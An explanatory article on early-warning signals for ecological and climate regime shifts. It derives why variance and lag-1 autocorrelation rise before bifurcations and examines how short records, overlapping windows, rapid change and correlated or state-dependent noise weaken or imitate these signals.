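# Early-warning signals for regime shifts: why variance and autocorrelation weaken, and which forecasting methods replace them

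## What a regime shift is and what a warning must predict

A regime shift is a large, abrupt and lasting change in how a system behaves, such as the collapse of a fishery, the drying of a savanna into desert or the end of an ice age. Often, conditions outside the system had been changing only slowly before the shift. An early-warning signal is a pattern in measurements taken before the shift that helps people anticipate it. For about two decades, the usual signals have been scalar indicators, which are single numbers computed from a stretch of data. The two most common are the variance and the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each observation and the one before it. Newer methods fit explicit models to the data or train neural networks on it.

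Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost its clear water this way and took about 25 years to get it back. The lake was created in 1957 and averages 1.5 metres deep. In its first years the water was clear to the bottom everywhere, and meadows of stonewort grew there. Sewage works and farm streams then loaded the water with phosphorus. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues report in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* that the plants lost their dominance in the late 1960s, at phosphorus levels above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and that year-round blooms of cyanobacteria followed. In 1979 managers cut the phosphorus input from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1. The algae soon thinned, but the water stayed murky. The plants returned only when phosphorus fell below 0.10 milligrams per litre, less than half the level at which they had vanished,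 and the whole lake was not clear again until 1996.

The lake's state is the set of quantities that describe it at a given moment, such as clarity and plant cover. Phosphorus is the control parameter, the slowly changing condition that moves the lake towards or away from a threshold. A state is stable if the lake returns to it after a small disturbance, such as a storm that stirs up the mud.

Each state persists because of feedback, a loop in which an effect strengthens its own cause. Stonewort holds down the sediment and shelters the tiny animals that eat algae, which keeps the water clear, and clear water lets in the light that stonewort needs. In the turbid lake, wind and bottom-feeding bream kept the mud suspended, and plants could not grow back in the dark. So the lake could be in either state over a range of phosphorus levels, depending on its past. This dependence on the past is called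 hysteresis, and it means that reversing the cause of a shift may not restore the earlier state.

The real lake was more complicated than this account. For about a decade, the water was clear over the plant beds but turbid in the deeper parts, and Ibelings and colleagues count this as a third state. They also concede that field data alone cannot prove cause and effect.

### The valley picture and three bifurcations

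The standard picture is a ball in a landscape. The ball's position is the state of the system, the valley floors are stable states, and the hilltop between two valleys is the point of no return. The control parameter sets the shape of the landscape. The ball moves as if through syrup, without momentum, at a speed proportional to the slope. After a push, it returns to the bottom quickly in a steep valley and slowly in a shallow one. The speed of this return is the restoring rate.

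*Expecting the Unexpected* (Dakos, 2011) describes how the valley narrows and flattens as a threshold approaches. As it narrows, a smaller push is enough to move the system out, and as it flattens, the system takes longer to recover from a push. This slowing of recovery is called critical slowing down. Most of the theory of early warning is based on it because it changes the small everyday fluctuations of a system that is still well inside its valley. The landscape is a simplification. Every system with one variable has one, but most systems with many variables do not. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a generalised landscape that serves much the same purpose for those systems.

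A bifurcation is a value of the control parameter at which a state loses stability or disappears. In a fold bifurcation, the type most often assumed for lakes and climate, a stable state vanishes. Near such a point, a change of variables reduces very different systems to the same short equation:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r - x^2$$

Here x is the state and r is the control parameter. When r is positive, x stops changing at two values, √r and −√r. If x is slightly above √r, then x² exceeds r and x falls back. If x is slightly below √r, it rises, so √r is a valley floor. Near −√r, any small disturbance grows, so −√r is a hilltop. The valley floor and hilltop are 2 units apart when r is 1 and 0.4 apart when r is 0.04, and they merge when r is 0. When r is negative, x falls whatever its starting value.

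Nothing in the equation stops that fall. The equation describes the lake only near the vanishing state, and it leaves out the features that determine where a real lake settles.

In a transcritical bifurcation, two steady states meet and exchange stability. This can happen when a population's death rate slowly rises. Extinction is always a steady state, because a population of zero stays at zero, but it becomes stable only when deaths outpace births, and at that point the surviving population has shrunk to zero. A Hopf bifurcation turns a steady state into an oscillation, as when predator and prey numbers begin to cycle. Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* that a transcritical bifurcation is usually smooth but sometimes abrupt, and that a Hopf bifurcation can be either.

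Critical slowing down precedes all three types, so a warning can correctly signal an approaching bifurcation even when no regime shift follows. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* that slowing down can even accompany smooth changes without a tipping point.

### Tipping without a bifurcation

A system can also leave its state while that state is still stable. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) distinguished three routes to tipping and showed each in the same simple model of the Earth's average temperature, in which a colder planet has more ice and reflects more sunlight.

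- **Tipping by bifurcation.** They dimmed the incoming sunlight slowly until the warm state disappeared.
- **Noise-induced tipping.** They held all conditions fixed and added random disturbances, which eventually pushed the temperature over the hilltop.
- **Rate-induced tipping.** They moved the planet's reflectivity smoothly from one setting to another, with a stable warm state available the whole way. When the constant that set the speed of the change was 0.18 per year, the temperature lagged behind and then caught up. At 0.19 it never did. The valley had slid sideways faster than the ball could follow.

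The theory of critical slowing down applies only to tipping caused by a bifurcation, and only when the control parameter changes slowly compared with the system's recovery. Noise-induced and rate-induced tipping can occur without a change in stability, so Ashwin and colleagues saw no reason to expect the usual methods to work for them. In pure noise-induced tipping, the system's stability stays the same until it tips, so there is no slowing down to detect. A single large shock, such as an asteroid impact, also produces no advance signal in the climate record.

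Sources disagree about whether rate-induced tipping gives a warning. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, hold that no slowing down precedes it, while Dakos and colleagues think a warning is possible. The first claim looks too strong. In some of the cases Ashwin and colleagues studied, the valley moves at a constant speed, and to an observer moving with it, the system's failure to keep up is itself a fold bifurcation, with the speed as its control parameter. Recovery should therefore slow if the speed increases gradually, but if conditions suddenly start to change too fast, there is no gradual approach to detect.

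Real transitions tend to combine these mechanisms. In the fold equation, cutting r to a quarter halves the distance from valley floor to hilltop and reduces the height of the hill to an eighth. Random disturbances can therefore tip a system much more easily as it approaches a bifurcation, and with noise it will usually shift before reaching the bifurcation. Such a shift may well come with a warning, even though a random push triggered it.

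### What a forecast can be about

Whether a transition is coming is the question that rising variance and autocorrelation address, and they address no other.

Predicting when a shift will come is harder. A trend in variance doesn't give a date, and the date depends partly on how the control parameter changes in the future. If phosphorus in Lake Veluwe had stopped rising at 0.15 milligrams per litre, the clear state might have lasted indefinitely. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe a "substantial" gap between detecting a change and predicting what will happen and when.

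A forecast may also identify the type of transition. Bury, Bauch and Anand (2020), in *Detecting and distinguishing tipping points using spectral early warning signals*, warn that conventional signals may not distinguish the onset of oscillations from a jump to a distant state. Those signals reflect how a system recovers from small disturbances. That recovery depends on the linear part of the dynamics, which weakens before all three bifurcations. The bifurcations differ mostly in their nonlinear terms, which matter only once fluctuations grow too large for the linear approximation to hold.

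A warning must also predict the state that follows the shift. Knowing the type of bifurcation helps, since a Hopf bifurcation leads to oscillation, but a fold means only that the present state will vanish. To predict how murky a lake will become, or whether it will stay murky for decades, a forecaster needs information about the alternative state, either from a model or from data that cover that state.

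### How to score a warning

To compare methods, researchers need records that ended in a transition and also null series, which are records in which no transition was approaching. An alarm counts as true if the record ended in a transition and false if it is a null series. Some null series come from real systems. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter and colleagues added predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and a neighbouring lake that they left alone provided the null series. More often, researchers simulate null series on a computer. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings fitted a model of a stable system to each record and generated 500 artificial records from it. Simulated null series are easy to produce, but their quality depends on the model.

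Here is a made-up example. Eight lakes each have ten years of monthly clarity readings. Four of the lakes then turned turbid and four stayed clear. For each lake an analyst computes the variance in a sliding window and summarises its trend with Kendall's tau, a rank statistic that runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. The lakes that turned turbid score 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. Those that stayed clear score 0.7, 0.3, 0.0 and −0.4. The outcome depends on where the analyst sets the alarm:

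| Alarm if tau exceeds | True alarms (of 4) | False alarms (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 2 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-alarm rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible setting. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen transition record scores higher than a randomly chosen null series. In the example, the lake that turned turbid scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

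The stable lake with a tau of 0.7 is a realistic example. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a stable system and got a trend of 0.7 in autocorrelation by chance.

The AUC averages over all alarm settings, including those with so many false alarms that nobody would use them. Some studies therefore fix the false-alarm rate and report what share of transitions the method detects. With false alarms held at 5%, Boettiger and Hastings found that rising variance detected 5% of the crashes they had simulated from a laboratory population of water fleas, the same as random alarms would. Neither measure gives the probability that a particular alarm is true, because that also depends on how rare transitions are.

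Lead time is the time from a warning to the transition, provided the warning could have been issued using only past data. Suppose a lake turns turbid in month 120, and an analyst later finds that the indicator crossed the alarm level in month 90. If the analyst first removed the long-term trend with a smoothing curve fitted to all 120 months, the value for month 90 contains information from later months. If the analyst repeated the calculation using only the data available at each date, the crossing might come in month 111, and the lead time would be 9 months instead of 30.

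The date of the transition also needs to be defined carefully. In the whole-lake experiment, the signals appeared more than a year before the transition was complete, but the food web was already reorganising when they appeared.

### From magnets to neural networks

Physicists first observed critical slowing down near the temperature at which magnets lose their magnetism. Wissel extended the idea to systems such as animal populations in 1984, but few people followed it up for two decades. Held and Kleinen then found rising autocorrelation in a simulated collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation in 2004, and Carpenter and Brock found rising variance in a lake model in 2006. *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008) provided evidence from real records. It reported rising autocorrelation before eight ancient climate shifts,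 though the study's randomised series suggested that about half of the trends could be due to chance. In a 2009 *Nature* review, Scheffer and colleagues argued that the same signals might work for ecosystems, climate, epileptic seizures and financial markets. The literature then grew quickly. For their 2024 review, Dakos and colleagues found 887 publications from 2004 to early 2023, compared with 11 from the four decades before. Researchers began using machine learning around 2020. Bury and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated fold, transcritical and Hopf bifurcations to predict which type was approaching, as well as to warn of the transition. In *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions*, Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022) also trained on simple simulated systems and tested the result on real transitions. By 2025, Zhuge, Li and Chen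 had used the same approach to predict when a transition would occur, in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*.

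## Why variance and autocorrelation rise before a threshold

The most direct way to find a lake's restoring rate is to disturb the lake and time its recovery. Dakos and colleagues note in their 2024 review that this requires a well-defined disturbance and a clear idea of when the system is back in its stable state, and real systems may lack either. But weather, births and deaths disturb natural systems all the time, and the size and duration of the resulting fluctuations depend on how fast the system recovers. Variance and autocorrelation are two ways to infer the restoring rate from those fluctuations.

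### Two formulas from one equation

Let y be the distance between the system's state and the floor of its valley. Close to the floor, the slope of a smooth valley is very nearly proportional to that distance, so the system moves back at a speed of ky, where k is the restoring rate. In mathematical terms, if the state follows dx/dt = f(x), then f is zero at the stable state, and k is minus the derivative of f there. Replacing the curve f by a straight line in this way is called linearising. With random disturbances added, the equation becomes

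$$dy = -k\,y\,dt + s\,dW$$

Here dW is a random kick during the short time dt, with mean zero and variance dt. Each kick is independent of every earlier one, which makes the noise white. The constant s sets the strength of the kicks. The equation describes what physicists call an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Without the noise, the displacement caused by a push would shrink in proportion to e^(−kt), falling to about 37% of its original size after a time 1/k.

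The variance V follows from a balance. During dt, y changes to (1 − k dt)y plus the kick. Squaring this and averaging gives a new variance of (1 − k dt)²V + s² dt, because the kick is independent of y and the cross term averages to zero. Once the fluctuations have settled, the new variance equals the old one. Dropping the negligible dt² term leaves 2kV = s²: recovery removes variance as fast as noise supplies it. Hence

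$$V = \frac{s^2}{2k}$$

For the autocorrelation, suppose that an observer takes a reading every Δt. By the next reading, the present deviation has shrunk by a factor of e^(−kΔt), and the kicks that arrived in between have nothing to do with it. The correlation between successive readings is therefore

$$\rho_1 = e^{-k\,\Delta t}$$

As the recovery rate k falls to zero, the variance V grows without limit and the lag-1 autocorrelation ρ₁ rises to 1. The system recovers more slowly from each disturbance, so the effects of successive disturbances accumulate and each reading resembles the one before.

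Le Penru, Bury and colleagues (2025), in *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points*, derive the same results by solving the equation directly. They also treat systems that change in discrete steps, such as insects with one generation a year. In these systems, the next deviation is α times the present one plus a new random disturbance, and α is the lag-1 autocorrelation. Analysts can therefore estimate α simply by regressing each observation on the previous one.

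The noise strength s appears in the formula for variance but not in the one for autocorrelation. If storms over a lake became twice as strong, the variance of its fluctuations would quadruple with no loss of stability, and the autocorrelation would not change. Analysts therefore usually want to see both indicators rise together.

### The fold, worked through

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, apply these formulas to the fold:

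$$dX = -(X^2 + L)\,dt + s\,dW$$

Apart from the noise, this is the fold equation given earlier, with L in place of −r. The control parameter L starts negative and rises towards the threshold at zero. The valley floor is at √|L|, where the slope gives k = 2√|L|. The variance is therefore s²/(4√|L|) and the lag-1 autocorrelation is exp(−2√|L| Δt). With s = 0.02 and a reading every 0.5 time units, the values are:

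| L | Distance covered | k | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Floor to hilltop, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 200 |
| −0.25 | 75% | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.61 | 71 |
| −0.04 | 96% | 0.4 | 0.0005 | 0.82 | 18 |
| −0.01 | 99% | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 6 |

The variance doubles only when three quarters of the distance to the threshold is gone, so most of the warning comes near the end. If L rose steadily and took 40 years to reach zero, the first doubling would take 30 years and the second would take another seven and a half.

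Autocorrelation seems to do better, rising from 0.37 to 0.61 over the same first stretch, but the size of the rise depends on how often the observer takes a reading. With ten times as many readings, one every 0.05 time units, the four values would be 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, leaving little room for a visible rise. With a reading every 5 units, they would be 0.00, 0.01, 0.14 and 0.37, so autocorrelation would barely rise until the last few per cent of the approach. Bury and colleagues make the same point about lag times in general and suggest computing the autocorrelation at several of them.

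The last column of the table shows where the formulas stop being useful. Linearising is safe while the fluctuations are small compared with the distance from floor to hilltop, which is still just barely true at L = −0.01. At roughly L = −0.0009, the formula gives a standard deviation equal to that distance, but by then a random kick would almost certainly have tipped the system. So no record from a noisy system shows the infinite variance that the theory predicts at the threshold.

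### How the rise depends on the bifurcation

For other bifurcations, the variance is still inversely proportional to the restoring rate, but the restoring rate shrinks differently. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, gives a short derivation. The standard equation for a transcritical bifurcation is dx/dt = ux − x². While u is negative, the stable state is at zero and the restoring rate there is simply |u|. Before a Hopf bifurcation, the restoring rate is the rate at which oscillations die away, and it also falls in direct proportion to the distance from the threshold. In general,

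$$V \propto (\text{distance to the threshold})^{-\gamma}$$

with γ = 1/2 for the fold and γ = 1 for the transcritical and Hopf bifurcations. With three quarters of the distance gone, the variance has doubled before a fold and quadrupled before the other two. At 99%, it has grown 10-fold and 100-fold. The fold therefore gives the weakest rise for a given share of the distance covered. Masuda also uses the law in reverse, fitting the curve to measured variances to estimate where the threshold lies.

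Kuehn (2011), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, derived these laws for systems with small noise and slowly changing conditions. They hold as the system approaches the threshold but fail in a small zone around it, whose size depends on the noise and the speed of the change. Kuehn regards this failure as mattering little in practice, since a system in that zone is so close to its jump that a warning would be hard to use. The laws' requirement of constant noise strength is more of a problem, because the exponents change if the noise strength varies with the control parameter.

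Before a Hopf bifurcation, a system already tends to oscillate, so its autocorrelation is e^(−kΔt) multiplied by a cosine with the period of that oscillation. Bury and colleagues show that the autocorrelation rises if readings are less than a quarter of a period apart, but falls if they are about half a period apart, because a reading near a peak is then followed by one near a trough. If a population approaching a yearly cycle were counted every six months, its autocorrelation would fall towards −1.

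The power spectrum, which shows how the variance is divided among slow and fast fluctuations, changes in both cases. Before a fold, slow fluctuations gain the most power, an effect called spectral reddening because red is the low-frequency end of visible light. When k falls to a tenth of its initial value, as in the table, the total variance increases 10-fold and the power of the slowest fluctuations increases 100-fold, while the power of fast fluctuations hardly changes. Before a Hopf bifurcation, the power instead concentrates at the frequency of the coming oscillation.

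Skewness, the lopsidedness of the fluctuations, comes from the nonlinear part of the dynamics, which linearising leaves out. Near a fold, the valley wall is gentler on the side facing the hilltop, so excursions in that direction go further and last longer. Skewness therefore rises if the alternative state lies above the present one and falls if it lies below.

### From a record to a trend

The formulas assume fixed conditions and known noise. In a real record the conditions drift and s is unknown, so analysts compute each indicator on successive stretches of the record and look for a trend. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) is a practical guide to this procedure and demonstrates it on a simulated resource under grazing. The simulation raised the grazing rate past a fold over 1,000 time steps, and the biomass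 collapsed at about step 970.

The first step, preparing the data, meant keeping only the values from before the collapse. An analyst monitoring a live system does not have to choose a cutoff, because the record ends at the present. The values also had to be evenly spaced in time, at intervals shorter than the system's slowest recovery time. Interpolation can fill gaps, but it can also add correlation that was not in the original data.

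Then they removed the long-term trend. In the fold table, the valley floor sinks from 1 to 0.5 as L goes from −1 to −0.25, while the standard deviation of the fluctuations around it is only about 0.01. The variance of the raw data would therefore almost entirely reflect the sinking floor. The usual remedy is to draw a smooth curve through the record, subtract it and analyse what remains. The guide used a moving average with bell-shaped weights and a bandwidth of 10% of the record. If the curve is too flexible, it follows the fluctuations, and subtracting it removes the signal. With very small bandwidths, the trend in standard deviation turned negative in places.

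Seasonal cycles need similar treatment. In *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems*, Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case, a model that jumps between two states in every cycle and so has no single equilibrium. They cut the record at each jump, detrended the pieces separately and computed one variance and one autocorrelation per cycle. The timing of the jumps within the cycle gave a stronger warning than either measure.

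The guide computed the indicator in a moving window that held 485 values, half the record, and advanced from the start of the record to the last value before the collapse. A long window gives a steadier estimate but blurs the change. If L in the fold example rises steadily from −1 to 0, the formula gives an average variance of about 0.00012 for a window covering the first half of the record and about 0.00028 for one covering the second half. The steep rise at the end then appears as only a little more than a doubling. Short windows follow the change better, but their estimates are erratic, and Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend at least 30 to 50 observations in each.

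Kendall's tau, the trend statistic from the example of the eight lakes, compares every pair of values in the indicator series:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{rising pairs} - \text{falling pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where n is the number of values. For the series 0.37, 0.41, 0.39, 0.52, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. Only the order counts. A variance that creeps up by 1% and one that grows tenfold both score 1 if they never dip. In the grazing simulation, autocorrelation scored 0.94. Skewness scored −0.48, in the direction expected for a collapse to lower biomass.

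It is hard to judge whether such a score means anything, because neighbouring windows share most of their data. One unusual stretch affects many windows in a row, so the indicator can drift up or down for long periods by chance. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall’s τ*, simulated 400 records of 12,000 values each from a grazing model with fixed conditions, moving the window 100 values at a time. With windows of half the record, this gives 61 values of the indicator. If those were independent, tau would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, and a score of 0.3 would look decisive. The actual spread was much wider. It also depended on window length: a score at the 90th percentile with windows of 5% of the record was only at the 60th percentile with windows of 50%. Tau is therefore very hard to interpret without the window length.

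The standard test compares the score with scores from surrogate series, which are artificial null series built to resemble the record. Dakos, Carpenter and their co-authors applied it to 970 evenly spaced values from a simulation with a known fold. They fitted the detrended data with a constant-coefficient linear model, in which each value depends on a few earlier values and random noise. They then used the model to generate 1,000 series of the same length, analyzed each with the same windows, and counted how often chance alone produced a trend as strong as the one in the original data. For autocorrelation, this happened at most once in the 1,000 series. The probability was 0.073 for standard deviation, which misses the conventional 5% level, and 0.8 for skewness, so the skewness trend was no stronger than expected by chance.

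Chen and colleagues recommend a quicker alternative, a modified Mann–Kendall test, which uses only the original record. It widens the expected spread of tau to allow for correlation within the indicator series. In their simulations with heavily overlapping windows, the ordinary test underestimated the spread, while the modified test estimated it closely.

Finally, the calculation has to be repeated with other settings, because a trend that appears with only one window length deserves little trust. The guide varied the window from 25% to 75% of the record, along with the smoothing bandwidth, and autocorrelation rose with every combination.

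Researchers look at the trend in the indicator because its level is not very informative. Global Tipping Points (2023) explains that detrending changes the absolute value. In practice, then, an autocorrelation of 0.9 does not translate directly into a restoring rate as it would in theory, and two lakes with the same autocorrelation may be at quite different distances from their thresholds.

### What the derivation assumes

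The noise has to be small enough that the system stays near the bottom of the valley, where the slope changes almost linearly with distance from the bottom. It also has to be additive, which means its strength cannot depend on the system's state. *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression* (2026) makes both assumptions before it replaces the full dynamics with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. The strength of the noise also has to stay constant over time, which is doubtful for a climate in which extreme weather is becoming more common.

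White noise is uncorrelated over time, which is never exactly true of real disturbances. The approximation works if the correlation in the disturbances fades much faster than the system recovers, as when weather changes over days and a lake recovers over months. If the disturbances stay correlated for as long as the system takes to recover, they contribute to the autocorrelation measured in the system.

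Recovery, in turn, has to be much faster than the change in conditions, or the system never settles into the balance on which the variance formula is based. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen compare the recovery time with the time left before the threshold, which is the remaining distance divided by the speed of approach. If L rises by 0.001 per time unit, then at L = −0.04 the system recovers in 2.5 units and has 40 left. At L = −0.01 it recovers in 5 and has 10 left. The recovery time grows as the time left shrinks, so the assumption always fails eventually, and it fails sooner when conditions change faster.

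The restoring rate must also fall. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe a population model by Titus and Watson in which the slow change makes the valley narrower and steeper as the transition approaches, instead of flattening it. Variance and autocorrelation therefore both fall, and an analyst who tests only for a rise would miss the approaching transition.

Last, the measured variable has to be part of the transition, as water clarity is when a lake turns turbid. The variance of rainfall over the lake would stay flat however close the lake came to losing its plants. Many measurements are only partly tied to the transition, and unrelated fluctuations in them can hide the rise in variance and autocorrelation until the threshold is close.

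## How short records, rapid change and noise weaken the signal

An analyst never sees the true variance or autocorrelation, only estimates from a limited number of readings. The errors in these estimates are often as large as the rise they are meant to reveal. For n readings with lag-1 autocorrelation a, the standard errors are approximately

$$\text{SE}(a) = \sqrt{\frac{1-a^2}{n}}, \qquad \frac{\text{SE}(V)}{V} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+a^2}{1-a^2}}$$

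For independent readings, the relative error of the variance would be √(2/n). It is larger here because each reading partly repeats the one before. With 100 readings at each stage, the fold example gives:

| L | Distance covered | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 0.37 ± 0.09 | 0.0001 ± 16% |
| −0.25 | 75% | 0.61 ± 0.08 | 0.0002 ± 21% |
| −0.04 | 96% | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 0.0005 ± 32% |
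| −0.01 | 99% | 0.90 ± 0.04 | 0.001 ± 45% |

Near the threshold, the variance estimate gets worse while the autocorrelation estimate gets better. Over the first three quarters of the approach, each indicator rises by only about two standard errors. That rise would just about count as evidence if the analyst knew in advance which two stretches to compare and conditions stayed constant within each.

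Taking more frequent readings barely reduces the error in the estimated variance. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, give the relative error as √(2/kT), where k is the restoring rate and T is the duration of the window. The product kT is the number of recovery times in the window. The error is 45% for a window of ten recovery times and 20% for a window of fifty. In the fold example, taking ten times as many readings over the same period would reduce the error at L = −0.25 only from 21% to 20%.

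A longer window helps but also blurs the change, so choosing its length is a compromise, as Lehnertz notes in *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions* (2024). The best length also changes as the threshold approaches. The indicators move further from their starting values, so a shorter window can show the difference, but a window of any given length contains fewer independent fluctuations. In a fold model with parameters estimated from sea surface temperatures, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found that a 50-year window could reliably show a rise in variance only from about 60 years before the threshold. At that point, showing a rise in autocorrelation would have taken about 75 years of data.

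Chen and colleagues simulated how scarce data affect the trend. They moved their grazing model steadily towards its transition in 400 runs, recorded 20,000 values per run and then thinned the records. With 2,000 values or more, Kendall's tau clearly tended to be positive. With 200 or fewer (twenty years of monthly readings make 240), the scores were spread almost evenly around zero, as they would be for a system that was not approaching a transition. Part of the loss came from detrending, which can remove the slow fluctuations that carry the signal when the record is sparse.

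### Overlapping windows and Kendall's tau

A window that covers half of a 100-reading record and moves one reading at a time gives 51 values of an indicator. Only the first and last windows share no readings, so an apparent trend across the 51 values is closer to a single comparison between the two halves of the record.

Gamot, Thibeau-Sutre and Van Dooren (2026), in *On the robustness of Mann-Kendall tests used to forecast critical transitions*, measured how often this misleads. They simulated systems under fixed conditions near several types of bifurcation and computed tau for each record. With large windows, most tau values were strongly positive or strongly negative and few were near zero, whereas the Mann–Kendall tests assume a bell-shaped distribution. This pattern hardly changed with the type of bifurcation or the choice of indicator. When the window was half the record, the tests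 raised false alarms in more than half the records at a setting that should have given 5%. Even when the window was one-twentieth of the record, the false-alarm rate was above 5%. Moving the window in larger steps reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and with half-length windows, steps of 5% of the record left only 11 indicator values per record.

This undermines the modified Mann–Kendall test that Chen and colleagues recommended. Their correction widens the bell curve to roughly the right spread, but the true distribution is not a bell curve. Comparing the data with surrogate series is safer because both pass through the same overlapping windows. Even so, the comparison tests only against a process with constant properties. As Chen and colleagues point out, a p-value of 0.001 means that such a process would rarely produce the observed trend. It does not make a transition 99.9% likely.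 Conditions may be changing without leading to a bifurcation, and surrogates that hold everything constant leave out that possibility.

Masuda lists three limits of tau that remain even when analysts compute it carefully. First, no value of tau marks the point at which a bifurcation becomes likely. Second, tau can be high when no bifurcation is coming. In 100 simulations of a stable system whose fluctuations grew with the control parameter, tau for the variance averaged 0.87, compared with 0.78 in simulations that approached a fold. The stable system scored higher because tau measures how steadily the variance rises, and before a fold the variance stays nearly flat for most of the approach. Third, tau doesn't measure the remaining distance to the bifurcation, so a score of 0.8 could precede a collapse by one year or by fifty.

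### When conditions change too fast

Suppose L in the fold example rises from −1 to 0 over 400 readings. When L reaches −0.04, the true variance is 0.0005, but a window of the latest 100 readings goes back to L = −0.29, and the average variance over that window is only 0.00027. Masuda's simulations avoided this problem by holding the control parameter still for 100 readings at each of up to 50 levels, which used up to 5,000 readings in all. Hastings and colleagues note that many warning methods need longer and better data than ecologists have.

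A fast-changing system can also pass its threshold before anyone notices. In the fold equation, if L rises by 0.001 per time unit without noise, x plunges only about 23 time units after L passes zero, because the slope where the valley used to be is still gentle. An analyst who dates the transition by the visible collapse will treat readings from this delay as if they came before the transition, and so overstate the lead time. Hastings and colleagues point to coral reefs as a case where quick action during such a delay might still rescue a system that has already tipped.

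Rate-induced tipping can give a warning if the speed of change increases gradually. To see how strong the warning could be, let the valley in the equation dx/dt = r − x² slide upwards at a speed v. For an observer moving with the valley, y = x − vt is the state, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = (r - v) - y^2$$

The restoring rate is now 2√(r − v). With r = 1, it is 2 when the valley is at rest. If the valley's speed rises slowly to 0.99, the restoring rate falls to 0.2 and the variance rises tenfold, as before an ordinary fold. If the valley instead abruptly starts moving at 1.1, the system crosses the hilltop after about 8 time units, or 16 readings at the fold example's sampling rate. All the data from before the valley moved show a restoring rate of 2.

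*Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) describes rate-induced tipping as involving no loss of stability. This is true of the stable state if conditions are frozen at any moment, but not of the system as conditions change. According to Hastings and colleagues, a single critical rate of change exists only if the system moves between steady states. If it oscillates or behaves chaotically, whether it tips can depend on its position in the cycle when conditions change, so runs at the same rate can have different outcomes. Researchers have trained classifiers on simulated examples of rate-induced tipping.

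### Noise that hides or imitates the rise

The derivation of the two indicators assumed that each disturbance is independent of earlier ones, that the disturbances' strength is constant, and that measurements have no error. When these assumptions fail, the indicators can show a trend even if the system's stability never changes. In the table, the restoring rate is always 1, and readings are 0.5 time units apart.

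| What changes | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances double in strength | × 4 | 0.61, unchanged |
| Memory of the disturbances lengthens from 0.1 to 2 time units, at the same typical size | × 7 | 0.67 → 0.95 |
| Measurement errors grow from zero to the size of the real fluctuations | × 2 | 0.61 → 0.30 |
| Better instruments remove those errors | × ½ | 0.30 → 0.61 |

**Red noise.** Disturbances with memory, such as slow changes in ocean temperature, push a system in the same direction for some time. In their 2026 paper, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen work out the consequences. If the disturbances lose their memory at a rate b, then

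$$V = \frac{s^2}{2kb(k+b)}, \qquad \rho_1 = \frac{b\,e^{-k\Delta t} - k\,e^{-b\Delta t}}{b-k}$$

When the disturbances are themselves correlated, the variance still grows without limit and the autocorrelation still approaches 1 as k falls to zero, but the autocorrelation starts closer to 1 and has less room to rise. If the disturbances have a correlation time of 5 time units, a fall in k from 2 to 0.2 raises the autocorrelation only from 0.96 to 0.995, whereas with white noise it would rise from 0.37 to 0.90. The variance grows 55-fold instead of 10-fold. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen warn that this faster growth may still be harder to detect, because strongly correlated readings require longer windows.

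Red noise with constant statistical properties therefore hides the rise in autocorrelation. If the noise's memory lengthens, variance and autocorrelation can both rise even when the system itself is not slowing down, as the second row of the table shows. *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) treats this false slowing down as the sharpest available test of any proposed theory of early warning. Some newer estimators explicitly model the noise's memory to separate it from the system's.

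**State-dependent noise.** In many populations, the size of the disturbances depends on the number of individuals. If the noise strength in the fold example is proportional to x, it shrinks as the valley floor sinks, and the variance becomes proportional to √|L|. The variance then halves over the first three quarters of the approach, whereas constant noise would double it. The autocorrelation still rises. This case is extreme because the valley floor sinks to zero, while real populations usually collapse from a larger size. Conversely, a population that becomes more exposed to bad weather as it shrinks will give a false warning, because its variance will rise even if it is in no danger of an abrupt collapse.

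Gamot and colleagues observe that modellers often choose between constant and state-dependent noise without giving a reason, and make opposite choices for similar systems. The success rate of variance as a warning signal in simulations depends partly on that choice.

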